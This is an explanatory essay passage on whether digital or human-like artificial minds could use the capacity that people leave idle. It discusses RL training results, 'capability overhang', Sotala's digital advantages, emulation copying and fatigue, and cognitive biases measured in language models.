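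Longer training may also help. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the ProRL project kept extending the range of problems a model could solve on some difficult tasks but reached a plateau on others. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns of internal activity linked to reasoning that were absent early in reinforcement learning and present by the end. These new patterns suggest that the model learned something, but not necessarily that it can solve problems it never could before.

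Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tracked 60 basic skills in agents that work by typing commands. Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning stayed rare afterward, but the agents combined skills quite differently on particular tasks. Similarly, someone who can already chop, fry and season still learns something when she first combines those skills to cook a good curry.

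Pass@k can also make the original model look more useful than it is. A user who gets 100 answers, of which two are right, needs a way to recognise those two. A program can check code, but nobody has such a checker for most essays or business decisions. In such cases, raising the chance of success from 2% to 60% makes the model more useful, even if it doesn't expand the range of answers the model could produce.

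RL can create new ability in other settings. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and became far stronger than any person. The language models in these studies had at most 32 billion weights, and most of them had much less RL than the leading commercial models. The evidence suggests that when small models are given ordinary RL, most of the gain comes from ability they already had, but it doesn't show how much the largest models learn from RL.

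### Capability overhang

Even a well-trained model is of little use to people who don't know what to ask it. AI companies call the gap between what models can already do and what people get from them "capability overhang". Fortune (2026) reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote that most people and companies use today's powerful tools in a relatively shallow way. In support, OpenAI cites data from its chatbot ChatGPT showing that the typical power user uses seven times as much "thinking power" as the typical user.

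That figure measures computation, not benefit. Someone who asks for a pancake recipe needs very little reasoning from the model and would gain nothing from seven times as much. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's comparison of countries, in which the leading countries used three times as much reasoning as those with lower use. It adds that OpenAI can't see how much people use other companies' models.

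Many people use the tools very little. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the analyst Benedict Evans notes that 80% of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. He doubts that the users are at fault, and suggests that talk of a "capability gap" is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't yet meet a clear need (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI has a commercial interest in the capability-gap explanation, since people who used its models more would be more likely to pay for them.

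Both explanations may be partly right. The gains from better prompts, tools and longer reasoning show that users can get much worse results than a model is capable of. But a high score on a mathematics contest doesn't mean a model could do more of an accountant's work, because it may not have her files or be reliable enough to trust with them. Researchers could test this better by giving similar workers the same model, teaching half of them to use it well, and comparing the quality of the two groups' finished work.

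## Could a human-like artificial mind use what people leave idle?

Artificial networks leave some of their capacity unused too, so being artificial is not enough to make a mind use its idle capacity. Anyone who thinks a human-like machine would do better than people has to say which human limits it would escape, and how. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists many possible answers, both for emulations of particular people and for AGIs built from scratch.

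### Limits a machine might escape

*Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, argues that human intelligence stopped where it did partly because of accidental physical limits, such as how large a skull can fit through the birth canal. An AI's hardware could fill a building, and Sotala suggests that extra parallel hardware could act like a larger working memory, letting a mind consider more when making a decision. His evidence is that bigger brains are associated with higher intelligence among rats, among people and across species.

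In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of people and found a modest correlation, 0.24, between brain volume and intelligence scores. These studies compare brains that grew to different sizes, so they don't show what would happen if engineers attached extra neurons to an adult brain that had learned to work without them.

A computer could also supply more energy than a body does, but nobody has shown that a brain with more active neurons would think better.

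Boredom and fatigue are more promising, because they clearly limit how long people work. Sotala describes two remedies that Carl Shulman proposed for emulations. Engineers could save a copy of the emulated person when she was rested and motivated, and return to it whenever she began to tire. Or they could edit the simulated brain to remove the effects of tiredness. An AGI built from scratch might be unable to get bored in the first place.

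A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *AGI won't be a big deal* assumes that an AGI would work four times as long as a person, about the ratio of the 168 hours in a week to a 40-hour working week, and would use 1% as much energy. The contributor concludes that it would have a 400-to-1 advantage in running costs. The factor of four is easier to defend than the energy figure, which is doubtful because an H100 chip draws 35 times as much power as a brain for roughly the same estimated number of operations.

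Four times as many hours would make little difference to a single test but could add a lot to what a mind learned over the years, depending on the subject. In a later paper, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala stresses that practice improves a skill only when the learner gets good feedback. He cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which lists weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the experts who perform well, and clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and parole officers among those who perform badly. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a parole officer never finds out how the prisoners she kept inside would have behaved, however many hours she works.

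A digital mind might also be able to edit biases, such as the habit of answering an easier question than the one asked. Sotala gives the example of someone who is asked how much a company will grow in five years and answers with how fast it has grown so far. He also notes that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias (the feeling, after an event, that one knew it would happen). He infers that limited computing power causes at least some human errors, in which case a mind with more computing power would make fewer of them.

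The inference doesn't hold for every bias. In 2008 Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported that several well-known biases had little or no relation to students' ability scores. Mental shortcuts often work well, as Sotala acknowledges, so a mind without them might be slower and no more accurate.

Sotala's most ambitious proposal is to design new mental modules, parts of a mind that specialise in one kind of information. People see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light because their visual system corrects for the lighting. But when two programs calculate the same numbers in different ways, even a programmer has to work out that they are equivalent. Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a "codic cortex" that would perceive this equivalence as directly as people perceive blue. It might make a mind far better at programming, but because it would be a new part, its success would not show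 that people had been leaving an existing one idle.

Most of these proposals require engineers, or the mind itself, to understand the mind well enough to change it. Sotala admits that intelligence may be a collection of special tricks rather than something a compact theory could describe, in which case improvement would be slow. Another approach is to try changes on thousands of copies and keep the changes that help, though some harm might appear only after years. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a person could go through ten years of testing in under four days.

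### Six digital advantages

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that they expect to grow as computers improve. The table pairs each advantage with the human limit it would remove.

| Digital advantage | Human limit | Does the limit hold people back? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Reading about 240 words a minute | Yes, when there is a lot to read |
| Faster internal processing | Slow neurons and one decision at a time | Yes, when there is a deadline |
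| Larger working memory, better memorisation | Holding only a few items in mind | Probably, since people who can hold more tend to reason better |
| Moving to another computer | One brain, which ages | Yes over a lifetime, but hardly on a given day |
| Exact copying, including memories | Every person starts learning from nothing | Yes, because education takes decades |
| Direct sharing of experience | Teaching through speech and writing | Yes, for groups |

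Most of these would give a mind more capacity rather than help it make better use of the capacity it has. A mind with ten times the working memory might waste nine-tenths of it and still reason better than we do.

Copying and sharing come closest to using what people leave idle, because lack of time is the main limit on how much people learn. Sotala points out that a person needs two or three decades before starting productive work, and that raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years when he wrote. A digital worker could be copied after its training was complete. Copies of a neural network can also learn together. Each copy works on different tasks and calculates how its weights should change, and then every copy applies the average of those changes.

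Sharing has limits. Genewein and colleagues mention that watching someone else's experience isn't always enough to learn to make decisions. For example, a recording of a driver who always brakes before a bend doesn't show what would have happened if she hadn't braked.

Genewein and colleagues also describe an argument by Neil Lawrence that the limit on human communication may be useful. People can take in and pass on very little information compared with what their brains process, so they have to form compact models of the world and each other. A machine that could send and receive everything might never need such abstractions, and so might never form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human data seem to pick up human abstractions to some extent, but they leave open whether this is enough.

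### Why would a machine use all its capacity?

The same objection applies to all these hopes. In *Questions about AGI's Importance*, a LessWrong discussion that curi started around 2017, one side argued that people do not use their full computational capacity and asked why an AGI would. If the waste comes from how minds work, a machine that works the same way should be just as wasteful.

The reply was that unused capacity doesn't matter, because if the AI has 100,000 times a person's capacity and uses only 1% of it, it will still be 1,000 times as smart as a person who uses all of theirs.

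Let *C* be the capacity of each mind and *u* the share it uses. The ratio of used capacity is

(*u*_AI × *C*_AI) / (*u*_human × *C*_human) = (0.01 × 100,000) / (1 × 1) = 1,000

The calculation is correct, and it favors people because it counts all their capacity as used. If they also used only 1%, the ratio would be 100,000. On these figures, waste alone can't bring the machine down to our level unless it is vastly more wasteful than we are.

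The reply goes wrong when it turns 1,000 times the used capacity into 1,000 times the intelligence. That step requires ability to grow in proportion to capacity, and in most of the cases that researchers have measured it grows more slowly. A thousand is about 2¹⁰, so the machine has ten doublings over a person. What these are worth depends on the task:

| How ability grows with used capacity | What 1,000 times as much gives |
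|---|---|
| In proportion | 1,000 times the ability |
| With the square root | About 32 times the ability |
| By a fixed amount per doubling | Ten times that fixed amount |
| As in exhaustive search for proofs | Proofs ten symbols longer |

At Stockfish's 73 Elo points per doubling, ten doublings (about a 1,000-fold increase) would add 730 points, enough to win nearly every game. The real gain would be smaller because each doubling helps less than the last. It would still be a large advantage, but "1,000 times as good at chess" would be a poor description of it.

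The reply also assumes that the two minds use equally good methods. Sotala cites a standard production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Planning a factory's output is much simpler than general thought, but the example shows that a difference in method can outweigh a thousandfold difference in capacity. If the machine's methods were 1,000 times less efficient than a brain's, it would have no advantage left. The commenter expected the machine's methods to be more efficient, arguing that the process that builds an AI's software would be far better than evolution.

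The commenter called the figure of 100,000 a conservative lower bound, but it also needs support. If one H100 chip roughly matches a brain, as Carlsmith's estimate implies, 100,000 times a brain's capacity would take 100,000 chips, drawing 70 megawatts in total. Companies can build data centres of that size, but an artificial mind wouldn't automatically have the use of one. The owner might prefer to run many separate minds on the same chips. Using all the chips for one mind also wouldn't make a single train of thought run 100,000 times faster.

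Apart from hardware, the sceptical side also argued that a machine could think fast and still achieve little. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person might get as much done in a year as someone who lived for 10,000 years, but that person could get stuck, bored, unhappy or superstitious and achieve little. Speed doesn't prevent wishful thinking either. The other side replied that an AGI would have instant access to more facts than anyone can memorise, and would lack human biases. The sceptic pointed out that people can look facts up, and asked why an AGI couldn't be biased too.

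Whether it would be depends on how its makers built it, and "human-like" covers at least three very different designs.

### An exact emulation

An exact emulation of a person's brain inherits almost all of the person's internal limits, including limits whose original cause is gone. Its computer may have power to spare, but its simulated neurons stay quiet for as much of the time as the person's did, because the emulation reproduces the connections that keep them quiet. It gets tired if the copied chemistry includes whatever makes people tired. It is also as likely as the person was to skip checking a proof because the answer looks right.

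So the parity objection succeeds against this design, at least for what goes on inside the mind. The emulation does escape the shortage of time, since it need not age, it can run faster on better hardware, and its owner can copy it. Twenty-five copies of the woman who never studied Portuguese could each learn a different language, but no single copy would speak all 25. Sotala suggests that digital minds could share skills as self-contained modules, but only "to the extent that skills can be modularized", and a brain spreads each memory over many synapses that also serve other memories.

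Saved copies could even get round fatigue without anyone editing the emulation. Suppose the owner saves the emulation at nine in the morning, lets it work for four hours, then deletes that copy and starts another from the saved state. If each copy spends half an hour reading its predecessor's notes, six shifts provide 21 hours of fresh work a day. By comparison, the best violin students in Berlin practised alone for about three and a half hours a day.

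But each copy loses everything its predecessors learned except what is in the notes. That might be acceptable for processing insurance claims, but it would not work for a proof that needs months of growing familiarity with the problem. A copy that keeps what it has learned also stays tired until it sleeps. The emulated person may also object to being deleted after a few hours, though Shulman suggests that some emulations would accept it as long as other copies survived.

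### An emulation with edited motivation and rest

If engineers could remove tiredness without affecting memory, the emulation could work all day and keep what it learned. This design has the best chance of using the hours and effort that people leave unused. The emulation's working memory would be no larger than a person's, and most of its biases would remain.

The extra hours might still add less useful work than expected. If fatigue is a signal to switch to something more useful, boredom may be one too. A mathematician who never got bored might spend ten years on an approach that a colleague would have dropped after a month. The pruned reasoning models that kept repeating themselves after finding the right answer are a rough parallel, since they had nothing like boredom to stop them. An edited mind would need another way to notice that it was making no progress.

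Editing motives can also go badly wrong. Sotala describes "wireheading", in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not. An emulation distressed by the deaths of its friends might make itself believe they were alive, and then not want to correct that belief. He suggests guarding against this by testing the change on copies first or trying to prove mathematically that it leaves the mind's goals intact.

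### When does an edited mind stop being human-like?

People already differ in how easily they get bored, and many drink coffee to stay alert. An emulation that always felt as she did on her best morning would be unusual, but her friends would recognise her. It is harder to say the same of a mind with a codic cortex, or of one that could hold a thousand items in working memory at once. Sotala also imagines minds with no self-interest, whose copies would cooperate perfectly because none cared about its own survival. Few people would call such a mind human-like, even if its vision and language were exact copies of ours.

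No sharp boundary separates a human-like mind from a redesigned one, but a practical test for the claim about idle capacity is whether facts about people still predict what the mind will do. The claim starts from evidence about people, so that evidence supports an argument less the more the argument depends on editing the mind. For example, an adult can learn Portuguese in 600 to 750 hours of classes. If engineers have removed only an emulation's tiredness, that figure is still a good guide to how long the emulation would take. If they have redesigned its memory, the figure is a poor guide, and anyone who expects the new mind to learn faster needs evidence about the redesign.

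### A system that only behaves like a person

Today's language models resemble people mainly in what they write. They have no neurons to supply with energy and don't need sleep, and any capacity they leave unused is in their own networks. Lack of time is the human limit they most clearly escape. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. A person reading 238 words a minute without a break would need some 90,000 years to read that much.

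| Human limit | Exact emulation | Edited emulation | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly quiet neurons | Inherited | Inherited | Absent, but some weights are redundant |
| Boredom and fatigue | Inherited, unless restarted | Removed | No biological cause |
| Small working memory | Inherited | Inherited | Replaced by a limit on text length |
| Biases | Inherited | Mostly inherited | Some human, some reversed |
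| One lifetime to learn in | Mostly removed | Mostly removed | Removed |

*Plenty of Room Above Us* predicted that machines would be more rational than people because engineers could build them to approximate ideal probabilistic reasoning, which it called a leading approach. The strongest systems turned out to be networks trained largely on human writing, so there is no reason to assume they are free of human errors.

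*CogBias* (2026) reports that researchers found in 2024 that GPT-4 made two classic mistakes about probability roughly as often as people do. One, the conjunction fallacy, is judging that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. The other, base-rate neglect, is ignoring how common something is. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a test detects nine of them but also gives a false alarm for 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only nine of the 108 people who test positive are ill, or about 8%. Many people guess a far higher figure when they see the same facts as percentages. Giving the facts as counts of people, as here, reduces the error in both humans and language models.

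Newer models seem to do better on some tests of this kind. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-5 broke the rule under test in 18.8% of its judgements, and people broke it in 58.5% of theirs.

Anchoring has been more persistent. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) defines it as relying too much on the first number one encounters, even if the number is arbitrary. People first asked whether the Nile is longer than 500 kilometres tend to give lower estimates of its length than people first asked about 10,000. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* describes conflicting results. In one comparison of 11 models, the larger ones and those that reason at length were less susceptible. In another study, stronger GPT models still anchored when researchers had them reason step by step or told them to ignore the number.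 People also continue to anchor after a warning.

Models show some other biases in reverse. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for six biases. Anchoring went in the human direction, but four of the other five biases were reversed in every model. The evidence was strongest for framing, in which the wording of the options affects people's choices. Patients tend to prefer an operation that 90% survive to one that kills 10%, although the odds are the same. A model with the reversed bias would tend to prefer the one described as killing 10%. One possible cause is that training models to give answers people prefer overcorrected the original bias.

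Many tests would miss an error in the opposite direction from the human bias. *Conditional Cognitive Biases* scores each answer 1 if it shows the human bias, 0 if it is the rational choice and 0.5 if it could be either. That scale has no score for an opposite error, so a low average on such a scale shows only that a model doesn't make the human mistake.

These results support the sceptic in the LessWrong discussion, who suspected that an AGI could be biased too. They are also evidence against attributing all human bias to tired or overloaded brains, since models have no neurons and don't need sleep, but still anchor. The models may have learned to anchor from human text, or anchoring may be a side effect of using the numbers in a question, which usually works because they are often relevant to the answer.

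### Long tasks without fatigue

A language model's weights don't wear out during a working day, so it has no direct equivalent of a tired brain. Its success rate still falls as tasks get longer, which can look like fatigue. But a mind that never tired would show the same pattern if it had a small, constant chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. With a 99.9% chance of getting each step right, it would complete a 100-step task about 90% of the time and a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time:

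0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model could develop something closer to fatigue because the text it processes grows as it works. Old errors and abandoned plans stay in that text and may mislead it later. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same small problem at the start and end of a long job, then again after replacing the job's history with a short summary. If the agent did worse at the end and recovered with the summary, the accumulated text would be the cause. Replacing the history would then work much like switching to a rested copy of an emulation, with the same drawback that anything left out of the summary would be lost.
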